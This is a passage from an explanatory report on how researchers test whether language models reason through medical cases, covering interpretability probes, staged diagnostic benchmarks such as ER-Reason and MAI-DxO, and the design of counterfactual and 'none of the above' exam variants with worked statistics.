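- In 11, it gave too much weight to the wrong findings. In one case, it concentrated on a 76-year-old man's exposure to asbestos and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and long history of smoking.
- In 11, it made a mistake about treatment.
- In 9, it made a mistake in diagnosis, such as starting treatment before a necessary scan.
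- In 6, it misapplied an ethical or statistical principle.

One question required several steps of reasoning. The patient lacked IgA, a type of antibody. People with this deficiency more often have coeliac disease, which can prevent them from absorbing vitamin E, and a lack of vitamin E can cause anaemia and poor coordination. o1 connected the correct option with vitamin E but didn't connect vitamin E with the patient. o3-mini wrote that none of the options mentioned IgA deficiency and picked the only one that referred to antibodies. Its written reasoning suggests that it chose the option by matching a word.

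But that account may not be faithful, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for written reasoning in general. OpenAI doesn't publish the full chains of thought of o1 and o3-mini, so for those models the researchers probably read explanations written on request. That may be one reason DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 11,055 characters and o3-mini's only 1,319. Because the researchers read only wrong answers, they couldn't find cases in which bad reasoning still led to the right option.

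### Splitting a model's activity into features

Researchers can study the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, so they don't have to depend on its explanations. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, represents each token at each layer with 2,560 numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers in a more readable form. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes its two parts. An encoder converts the numbers into a longer list of "features", and a decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list:

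x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the model's original list of numbers, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so most f values are near zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active. They can also raise or lower its activity, which is called steering, and see whether the model's answer changes.

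These tools could help show whether a model that gives the wrong advice misread the case, or detected the danger but lost that information when it chose an option. But the sparse autoencoder features can miss clinically important details. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they may hardly change when a patient receives eight doses instead of three, and that the same weakness could affect negation, severity or the side of the body.

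Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They looked for features that were active near words typical of reasoning and increased their activity. At the better of two amplification strengths, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA. A gain of 1.7 points on MedMCQA was not significant.

The features affected the answers, but this doesn't show that they are part of a medical inference. Steering also made the chains of thought longer, roughly tripling their length on PubMedQA at the higher strength. The researchers doubt that length explains the gains, because longer chains were not more often correct within each condition. But models tend to write more about hard questions, which could hide a benefit from writing more. The researchers also didn't try boosting random features, so they can't rule out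 that other changes to the model would have worked as well.

### Cancer stages that depend on the prompt

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) altered cases and also examined models' internal activity. They tested GPT-5 and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 70B, with 355 variations on cancer cases that physicians had validated. One task was to determine the cancer's stage, a measure of how far it has spread. Doctors assign stages by explicit rules, based mainly on the tumour's size and whether it has reached lymph nodes or other organs, so the same findings should give the same stage in any format.

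Changing only the format of the prompt shifted the models' staging accuracy by over 50%. Models also gave definite stages when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one. These results are strong evidence of instability, and the second is particularly hard to reconcile with careful use of the staging rules. The size of the format effect is less clear, because "over 50%" could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, and some formats may make an answer harder to grade without changing the stage the model chooses.

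Modi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 hospital notes. In MedGemma, the most active features represented which word was present, and weaker ones represented its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the two kinds of information more evenly. Every model has to register the words it reads, and a weak feature can still determine an answer, so this difference doesn't show that MedGemma relies more on words than on meaning. It does suggest that a correction that works for one model may harm another. According to the researchers, the two models' encodings affected how well they responded when given retrieved information.

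### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may contain more information about a patient than its answers reveal. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard such as an overdose. In its written replies, the model flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%). The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

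The model flagged 45% of the hazards. The probe's 98.2% measures how well it ranks pairs of cases, where guessing would score 50%. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the two percentages measure different things.

Authorship also gave the probe an easy cue. Physicians had written 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless cases, most of which were real patient messages. A probe that detected only authorship would score about 83% on the same measure. The actual probe scored higher, but it may have relied partly on writing style and on words such as "overdose". Its score shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model had worked out that the patient was in danger.

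Steering did little to close the gap. A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but increasing the 20 most relevant ones didn't change which hazards the model flagged. This failure may be due more to the autoencoder than to the model, because the researchers trained it on only about 63,000 tokens and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which isn't very sparse. A different method, which pushed the model's activity towards the pattern typical of detected hazards, led the model to detect 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

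*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* reports a similar loss of information in 60 triage cases. In three small models, a few features that respond to medical text were active while the model processed the patient description but completely inactive when it chose an answer letter. A probe could identify emergencies almost perfectly from the model's activity during the description. When the probe used activity from the point of choice instead, its score on the same ranking measure fell to 87% for Gemma 3 4B, 84% for Gemma 3 12B and about 53%, close to guessing, for Qwen3 8B.

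These results don't show that the models ignored the patient when they answered. Gemma 3 12B still chose an acceptable option in 82% of cases, so clinical information must have reached the answer in some form that those few features didn't capture. The researchers had selected the features for distinguishing medical text from other text, so there is no reason to expect them to be active beside a list of answer letters. Altering features linked to the multiple-choice format in the 4B model changed at most 2 of its 60 answers, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the model's choices.

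### A diagnosis between the symptoms and the answer

The best evidence of a medical inference inside a model comes from a case that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. This was a sensible suggestion because her findings suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia.

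According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a model that merely associated words should show direct connections from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances". The researchers mapped the connections with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features activated one another as the model produced its answer. The patient's findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which fits the alternative.

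This intervention goes further than decoding information with a probe, because it shows that the unwritten diagnosis influenced the answer. The model's process comes close to what a doctor does when she forms a hypothesis and asks a question to check it. But the graph only approximates the model's computation, and this is a single short case. The researchers also changed the model's features rather than the details of the patient's case. The definition of inference used here requires the pre-eclampsia features to weaken when the woman's blood pressure is normal, and to stay the same when only her job or the phrasing changes.

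The same kind of intervention has also located a surface cue inside a model. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 158 cases in which rephrasing a question about a chest X-ray changed MedGemma 4B's yes-or-no answer, and found a feature linked to the phrasing. Removing the feature's effect reversed 15% of the changed answers, and holding it at a fixed level reduced such changes by 31%. Most of the changes must therefore have had other causes.

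Neither experiment compared the internal path with a written explanation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing the computation behind selected sentences in a chain of thought and checking it against the sentences' content, but its experiments are not medical. Most medical work of this kind still examines what models store, not how they use it. For example, *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) maps where five open models store their medical knowledge.

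## Working through a case as the facts arrive

An exam question gives all the findings at once. By the time a model reads about the man with painful urination, someone has already asked about his sex life, tested his urine, waited for the culture and narrowed the causes to four. In a clinic, the man might say only that it hurts to urinate. The doctor would have to think of possible causes, choose questions and tests, and revise her opinion as answers and results came in.

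Staged cases imitate clinical practice by releasing findings step by step or only on request. Some have no answer options, so a model can't succeed by picking the least wrong one. Staged cases also fit this report's definition of inference, because each new finding changes the facts and the experimenter can see whether the model's answer changes too. Recent models often reach the right diagnosis, sometimes more often than physicians, but they do less well when researchers score the steps along the way.

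### Scoring a change of mind

Medical educators developed the script concordance test to assess reasoning under uncertainty, where even experts disagree. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners compare the answer with the judgement of experienced doctors.

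Suppose that a doctor and a model score three findings for the man with painful urination, considering chlamydia and an ordinary bacterial bladder infection:

| New finding | Chlamydia: doctor | Chlamydia: model | Bladder infection: doctor | Bladder infection: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent unprotected sex | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| White cells in the urine | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Negative routine culture | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

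The model matches the doctor on only two of the six scores, but both rank chlamydia first when we add up their scores.

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, measure this kind of agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, four of the six scores differ by one point, so the average disagreement is 4/6, or about 0.67. If we paired the doctor's and the model's scores at random, it would be about 1.22. Kappa is 1 − 0.67/1.22 ≈ 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the doctor answers +2, a model answer of −2 counts as four times as much disagreement as an answer of +1.

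### Emergency patients, one finding at a time

ER-Reason uses the records of 3,437 patients who visited the emergency department of an academic medical centre between 2022 and 2024. Emergency physicians turned 194 cases into 787 script concordance items, with three to five possible diagnoses per case. Two physicians scored each item independently and a third settled disagreements. This work and the final rankings of the diagnoses produced 2,555 physician annotations.

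Eight models took the test. They also tried to pick the right diagnosis with all the findings at once, and again step by step with the physicians' written reasons for their scores:

| Model | Agreement on updates (κ) | Right diagnosis, all findings at once | Right diagnosis, step by step | Step by step, with physicians' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 61.9% | 70.1% | 88.1% |
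| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 53.6% | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 58.8% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 62.4% | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 61.3% | 63.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 56.2% | 62.4% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 77.3% |

The two physicians gave the same score only 52.6% of the time, so even an excellent reasoner would often differ from the answer key. The models' final rankings are better evidence of a weakness, because they correlated with the physicians' consensus at only 0.44 to 0.63, while the two physicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.766.

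Because the physicians' reasons helped the models so much, Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' difficulty lies partly in how they organise and update their beliefs, and not only in what they know. But the reasons also contained much of the information the models needed. One included both a medical fact, that a pulmonary embolism doesn't typically cause abdominal tenderness, and part of the correct ranking, that it is therefore the least likely diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may have helped by pointing the models to the most relevant diagnosis.

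The results with all the findings at once also count against their explanation that the models had the medical knowledge but lost track between steps. If that were so, the models should have done better this way, but seven of the eight did worse. Most of the differences are within the margin of error for 194 cases, and the prompts differed in other ways, but the results don't suggest that getting the findings in stages was the main problem. Having to score each finding may even have made the models take into account findings they would otherwise have neglected.

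Extra thinking didn't help either. GPT-5.2 performed about equally well with and without its thinking mode, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with thinking turned on.

In a separate task without a list of diagnoses, the best model matched the hospital's exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of patients and its broader category for 45.1%. These figures may be low partly because of how hospitals record diagnoses. If the hospital recorded only "chest pain", a model that names a likely cause gets no credit.

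### Good final diagnoses after poor lists

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At successive stages of each case, the models had to list the diseases to consider (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, make a final diagnosis and recommend treatment.

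According to Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

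The two figures seem to use different marking schemes. The 80% is a failure rate under all-or-nothing marking, in which an answer fails unless it includes every correct option and no wrong one. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) gives failure rates under the same scheme for final diagnoses, which were below 40%. With partial credit, accuracy on differentials was about 75%, according to Peter Attia's *Clinical performance of AI models*. Putting these together gives a fairer comparison:

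| Marking | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | about 75% | over 90% |
| All or nothing | under 20% | over 60% |

Strict marking alone can produce such a low score for differentials, because a model has to judge every option correctly and the chances multiply. A model that judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time would get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18). At 95% per option, it would do so 74% of the time.

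The marking therefore explains much of the gap but not all. In a regression on partial-credit accuracy, Rao and colleagues found that the models scored about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. Some of this difference is expected, because the model has less information at the start of a case and must judge which diseases belong on the list. The study didn't test physicians, so it is unclear how often a good doctor would reproduce the manual's lists.

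The failure rate also can't show that the models settled too early, because a differential counts as a failure whether it has one disease too many or one too few. A model could still reach a good final diagnosis after a poor differential, because the researchers gave every model the next set of findings regardless of its earlier answers.

Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning modes off, so the results may understate what the models can do. But the cases are public, and the researchers acknowledge that models may have seen them in training.

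Their overall score, PrIME-LLM, is easy to misread. It plots accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and measures the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible one:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that is 88% accurate on every kind of question scores 0.77, because the formula multiplies accuracies. Grok 4's score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean it answered 78% of the questions correctly. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%.

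### Choosing the questions and tests

In the cases Rao and colleagues used, someone other than the model decided which findings to reveal. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a more demanding test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The model decides what to ask, which medical tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, and each medical test adds to an estimated cost.

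Microsoft built a system for this task called MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions the patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, which appeared in *Science* in October:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
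| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is some of the strongest evidence that models can infer a diagnosis. The model has no options to compare and most of the findings are hidden, so it has to form some idea of what might be wrong before it can ask useful questions. It could still order a standard set of tests in every case, but that would raise the cost. According to Microsoft, MAI-DxO's estimated costs were between a third and a half of the physicians'.

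The models could have remembered some of the journal cases from training. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* reports that the journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025. MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), and these models may have been trained on the articles or on discussions of them. A model that recognised a case could name the disease after a few questions without reasoning from the facts.

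The emergency cases are less likely to be in the training data because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of hospital records that researchers have to apply to use. MAI-DxO scored almost as high on them as on the journal cases. That doesn't rule out memory in the journal cases, because typical emergencies should be easier, but it shows that the system can do well on cases that aren't famous. It also helps show whether the system can recognise common diseases as well as rare ones, a question that The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised about the 2025 version.

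The comparison with physicians depends heavily on the rules they had to follow. In the 2025 version, they worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and scored 19.9%. In the published study, they scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The physicians were all generalists, and hospitals normally refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The 47-point gap between MAI-DxO's 83% and the physicians' 36% is therefore weak evidence of how the system compares with a good hospital. This matters less for the question of inference, because the physicians' scores don't affect the system's.

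Most of the ability also seems to come from the language models rather than the panel. 凤凰网 reports that stronger underlying models produced much of the improvement, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel added only limited gains in emergency cases.

### Hospital records that were never published

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, including the Boston physician Adam Rodman, went further in avoiding published cases, which a model could have seen before. Some experiments in their 2026 *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, still used such cases, but one used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

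Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, describes a comparison of OpenAI's o1-preview with attending physicians. Both gave second opinions at three points: when the patient arrived, first saw a doctor, and was admitted to the hospital. Two other doctors scored the opinions without knowing which came from the model. The model did at least as well as the physicians at each stage, and its lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available.

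At the arrival stage, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for an attending physician. With so few patients, it is unclear whether the lead was more than chance. The exact McNemar test would give p = 0.049 if the model alone was right in 13 cases and the physician alone in 4, but p = 0.06 if those numbers were 14 and 5. Even without a real lead, the result suggests that the model could use unfamiliar facts. The cases were unpublished and came without answer options, so memorised questions or exam technique can't easily explain its success in two thirds of them.

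The records could still contain hints from the doctors who wrote them. If a doctor orders a scan of the lung arteries, a reader can guess that she suspects a pulmonary embolism. Such hints should be rarest when the patient arrives, before a doctor has examined them, so they are unlikely to explain why the model's lead was largest at that stage.

The physicians were also unusually restricted, since they gave their opinions from the written record and couldn't see or talk to the patient. Rodman told Narang that the result shows models can diagnose from real clinical data as well as from tidy vignettes. He also said models are good at combining information that a physician has selected, but not at the rest of the work, such as examining a patient or noticing hesitation in a voice.

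The two studies scored answers differently, which may explain why o1-preview did well when patients had just arrived, while Rao and colleagues found models weakest at the start of a case. In the first study, o1-preview got credit for naming the right disease or something very close to it. The models that Rao and colleagues tested had to reproduce the manual's whole list to get full credit. A doctor who correctly suspected appendicitis but forgot to list a kidney stone would get credit in the first study but not full credit in the second.

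### Knowing a rule and applying it

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They gave six models short clinical descriptions, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. For each item, they also wrote true-or-false questions about the medical or scientific rule involved.

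In one case, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The models had to judge a statement that this treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. Metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in patients whose kidneys work this poorly. The models reliably recognised this risk when the true-or-false question mentioned it, but often didn't take it into account when they judged the statement.

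The models averaged 92% on the true-or-false questions and 25% on the main task. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it reliably.

The answer key makes this conclusion less certain. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so an average of 25% suggests that the models often followed a different rule from the graders. OpenAI's o3 scored 0% on both the drug-combination items and the risk items. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, did best on the risk items, which would be surprising if those items measured reasoning well.

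The wound-treatment example shows how the labels could cause this. In a group of patients who all received silver sulfadiazine, 40% of wounds healed within 14 days, and the statement to be judged is that the drug speeds up healing. Without an untreated group for comparison, the result neither proves nor disproves the statement, so the right answer is "neither". The researchers praise a model for giving that answer, but their template labels such statements contradictions. If they graded with the template, that model got no credit. The metformin item has a similar problem, because a drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar.

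The true-or-false questions were also easier because they indicated which rule applied, while the main task required the model to identify the rule without that help. This difference has little to do with knowledge.

Some of the mistakes are real, however. One answer to the wound item said that 40% healing supported the claim that the drug works faster, even though the models almost always recognised the need for a comparison group when asked directly. The experiment had only ten items for each of the four types of reasoning, so it shows that this failure occurs, but not how common it is.

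Merenda and colleagues labelled 150 of their hard questions by whether they required abduction, deduction, both, or induction. OpenAI's o3 was the only model to score above 50% on three of the four groups, and every model had trouble with induction. But all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, so the trouble may come from that question set rather than from induction. On the hard PubMedQA questions, o3 scored 23%, below the 30% that random choice achieved, compared with 78% on the hard MedQA questions.

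A 2026 exam on prenatal diagnosis compares recall and case work more directly. According to *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, but on questions about patients, even the best model scored up to 25 points below a chief physician. The comparison relies on only one physician, but a specialist is a much stronger benchmark than the generalists who were compared with MAI-DxO.

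### How both sets of results can be true

The results are mixed partly because the studies used different cases and models. Merenda and colleagues used many questions that most AI systems had got wrong, while the journal's cases are difficult for doctors. People and models struggle with somewhat different questions, as the Spanish exams showed. Jullien and colleagues also tested older models, from 2025 or earlier, with a single prompt, whereas MAI-DxO used GPT-5.5 and could check its own conclusions before answering.

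Another reason is that a full case contains a lot of evidence. In the script concordance example, the model misjudged four of six scores but still put chlamydia first, because the errors were small and several findings supported the same diagnosis. Mehandru and colleagues show a real case of this kind, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis after making errors at intermediate steps. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would count this as a complete success and miss the errors that scoring every step would record.

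The answer to the metformin item depends on the kidney result, and no other finding can make up for missing it. Each mARC question likewise contains one fact that rules out the habitual answer. A model can therefore be good at diagnosing patients with many informative findings and still miss the one fact that makes a standard treatment dangerous.

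## How to build a test that separates the explanations

A model can reach the same answer by inferring it, following wording cues, preferring certain answer letters or remembering the question. To find out which it did, an experimenter has to change the question in ways that would make these methods give different answers. No single change separates all four, so a good test combines several and also has doctors answer the altered questions.

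### What each explanation predicts

The table describes four imaginary models, each of which answers in only one way. Real models probably mix them.

| Change to the question | Infers from the case | Follows wording cues | Prefers a letter | Remembers the answer | What the change separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail changed | Same answer | Same answer, unless the detail was a cue | Same letter | Same answer | Very little |
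| Decisive fact changed, so another option is correct | New answer | Old answer, unless the new fact is also a cue | Same letter | Old answer | Inference from memory and letter preference |
| Options reordered | Same answer | Same answer | Same letter | Same answer, or same letter if it remembers only that | Letter preference from inference |
| NOTA replaces a distractor | Same answer | Same answer | Same letter | Same answer | **Nothing** |
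| NOTA replaces the key, in the same position | NOTA, but with more difficulty | Most familiar remaining option | Same letter, now NOTA | NOTA, if it notices the gap | Wording cues from the rest |
| Options hidden | Correct answer, but with more difficulty | Correct answer, if the stem has strong cues | No prediction | Correct answer | Very little |
| New question, equally difficult | Same accuracy | Same accuracy | Same accuracy | Close to chance | Memory from the rest |

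All four models do equally well when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces a distractor, so a high score on that version doesn't favor any of the explanations, though the version is still useful as a control. Answers that stay the same after an irrelevant change are only slightly more informative.

Changing a decisive fact is the most informative test, but the new wording can itself be a cue. In the case of the man with painful urination, the tuberculosis version mentions night sweats and weight loss, which are so closely associated with tuberculosis that a model could reach the new answer by word association alone. Changing a number is less likely to give the answer away.

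A simple control can also check for cues in the options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes one that pairs each question with the options of a different question. A model that relies on the question should then pick the option that was correct for that other question only as often as chance would predict. A higher score would mean that the options contain cues to the answer.

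### Five versions of one question

A dosing question from MedQA illustrates how the changes work together. A 35-year-old man becomes short of breath after a 10-hour flight. His doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism and start intravenous heparin, which prevents clotting. He weighs 50 kg, heparin spreads through 60 mL per kg of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL. The loading dose is therefore 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The distractors are 3,000 units, 6,000 units, 30 units, and a statement that the dose can't be calculated.

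| Version | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1,500 units |
| Irrelevant change | The flight lasted 12 hours | 1,500 units |
| Decisive change | The man weighs 100 kg | 3,000 units |
| NOTA replaces the key | "1,500 units" becomes "No other option is correct" | No other option is correct |
| NOTA replaces a distractor | "6,000 units" becomes "No other option is correct" | 1,500 units |

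The new weight comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which asked models to alter questions themselves. The new weight changes one fact in the question, and the new correct answer is already among the options. A model that still chooses the old answer, 1,500 units, has either ignored the new weight or memorized that answer. A model that chooses 6,000 has probably calculated the volume in millilitres without multiplying by the concentration.

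Diagnoses rarely depend on a single number. If the man with painful urination had reported four months of symptoms instead of three days, and nothing else changed, chlamydia would still be a reasonable answer. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a useful rule for such cases, which is to alter only the group of findings that together support the diagnosis and keep the rest of the text exactly the same.

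For each version, the experimenter would take three steps:

1. Give the model the question without options, let it reason, and record its answer.
2. Show the options in a new order and ask it to choose.
3. In a separate conversation, ask how to calculate a loading dose, to check that it knows the rule.

Asking for an answer before showing the options prevents the model from working backwards from them. It also helps explain mistakes. A model that calculates 1,500 units but chooses 3,000 because 1,500 is missing can do the calculation but has trouble rejecting every option, while one that reaches 1,500 only when it is listed depends on the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. Reasoning models can still use the options because they start reasoning again once the options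 appear, so the researchers recommend reporting results from before and after that point separately.

The experimenter should reorder the answer options because a model may have memorized the letter of the published answer. All five versions should use the same new order, so that order can't explain a difference in the model's results. Ideally, the experimenter would repeat the whole set with the correct answer under each letter in turn.

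### How often NOTA should be correct

A model should gain nothing by always choosing NOTA or by always ignoring it. Raman and colleagues therefore make NOTA the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options. In the rest, they replace a random wrong option with it. With four options, a model that always chooses NOTA scores 25%, the same as blind guessing, and a model that never chooses it can score at most 75%.

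This precaution matters because models differ in how readily they choose NOTA. When Raman and colleagues showed models the options without the question, reasoning models chose NOTA 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, while NOTA was correct in 25% of cases. The reasoning models often wrote that the question might be a trick. In a test where NOTA was always correct, choosing it for that reason alone would make them look better at rejecting wrong answers.

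With the question visible, one of these models, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was more selective. It chose NOTA on 58% of the questions where NOTA was correct, and 85% of its NOTA choices were right.

Other models avoid choosing the phrase. *None of the Others* (2025) reports that replacing the correct answer with it lowered accuracy by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model and question set, and that some models did worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest that these models had learned in training that such options are rarely correct.

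An easy way to balance four-option questions is to make four versions of each, replacing a different option with NOTA each time, so that NOTA is correct in exactly one version. If a model answers each question in a new conversation, how often NOTA is correct can't influence its answers, so the balance affects only its score. Doctors who take a whole exam would notice how often NOTA is correct, so each doctor should see only one version of any question, and NOTA should be correct in a quarter of that doctor's questions.

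### Comparing two falls, in models and in doctors

Suppose that a model and a group of physicians take such a test, with these invented results:

| | Original | NOTA replaces a distractor | NOTA replaces the key | Difference between the two falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 88% | 60% | 30 − 2 = 28 points |
| Physicians | 80% | 79% | 65% | 15 − 1 = 14 points |

The smaller fall is the effect of having NOTA on the list. Subtracting it from the larger fall leaves the effect of removing the correct answer, which is 28 points for the model. Part of that effect occurs because rejecting every other option is harder for anyone, and the physicians' 14 points estimate this part. The remaining 14 points are the model's own weakness, which the test is meant to measure.

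Comparing drops in points can mislead when the two groups start from different scores, so the odds are a useful second check. Between the two NOTA versions, the model's odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 4.9 and the physicians' by a factor of 2.0, so the model still does worse by this measure.

No published medical experiment seems to provide all the numbers needed for this calculation. Tam and colleagues used general questions, and the two falls differed by about 36 points for the copy of Llama 3 8B that they trained without NOTA questions. For students, they cite only the fall when NOTA is the correct answer, and it comes from different questions.

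The "none of the above" (NOTA) option must also be worded the same way for every test-taker. Tam and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B chose the correct replacement 32.3% of the time when that option read "None of the above", but only 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

Even a clean 14-point excess could arise because the model chooses the least wrong option, tends to avoid "none of the above" or depends on familiar answers. The answers it gave before seeing the options would help distinguish these explanations.

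The test needs a human comparison group because small changes to a prompt affect people too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on everyday causal reasoning. Minor changes often caused both to fail, and their errors followed similar patterns. Testing only the models could have made this look like a weakness peculiar to LLMs.

### How many questions the test needs

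The number of matched pairs depends on the size of the fall and on how many pairs have a split result. If d is the fall and s is the share of split pairs, an approximate formula for McNemar's test is:

n ≈ (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall of 10 points, so d = 0.10, the formula gives:

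| Share of split pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 1% | 92 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 233 |
| 40% | 25% | 15% | 312 |

A reasonable plan would assume that the model answers exactly one version correctly in 20% of pairs, and would use at least 155 pairs. With the 68 pairs that Bedi and colleagues had, the test would detect a 10-point fall in accuracy a little less than half the time. Their clinician rejected 32 of 100 altered questions, so an experimenter who expects the same rate should start with about 228.

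Comparing the model with physicians takes more questions, because both results are uncertain. Suppose that the accuracies are close to those in the invented example, that the model's results on the two NOTA versions differ for 34% of questions, and that four physicians answer each question, one for each NOTA version. Detecting an excess fall of 10 points would then take roughly 430 questions and about 1,700 physician answers, or 17 physicians answering 100 questions each. This estimate treats the physicians' answers as independent, so the real number would probably be somewhat higher.

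### Who should write and check the questions

Clinicians need to check every altered question, especially when it contains NOTA. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls*, a guide for exam writers, warns against NOTA in questions that require judgement, because the candidate would have to compare the listed options with everything that isn't listed. Tam and colleagues therefore require a single definite answer and exclude options that form a natural sequence.

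The heparin question seems to meet this standard, but doctors often start heparin at 80 units per kg, which would be 4,000 units for this man. A doctor who used that rule instead of the numbers in the question would not find 4,000 on the list and would choose NOTA. That answer would be marked right when NOTA replaced the key and wrong when it replaced a distractor, which is another reason to include both versions.

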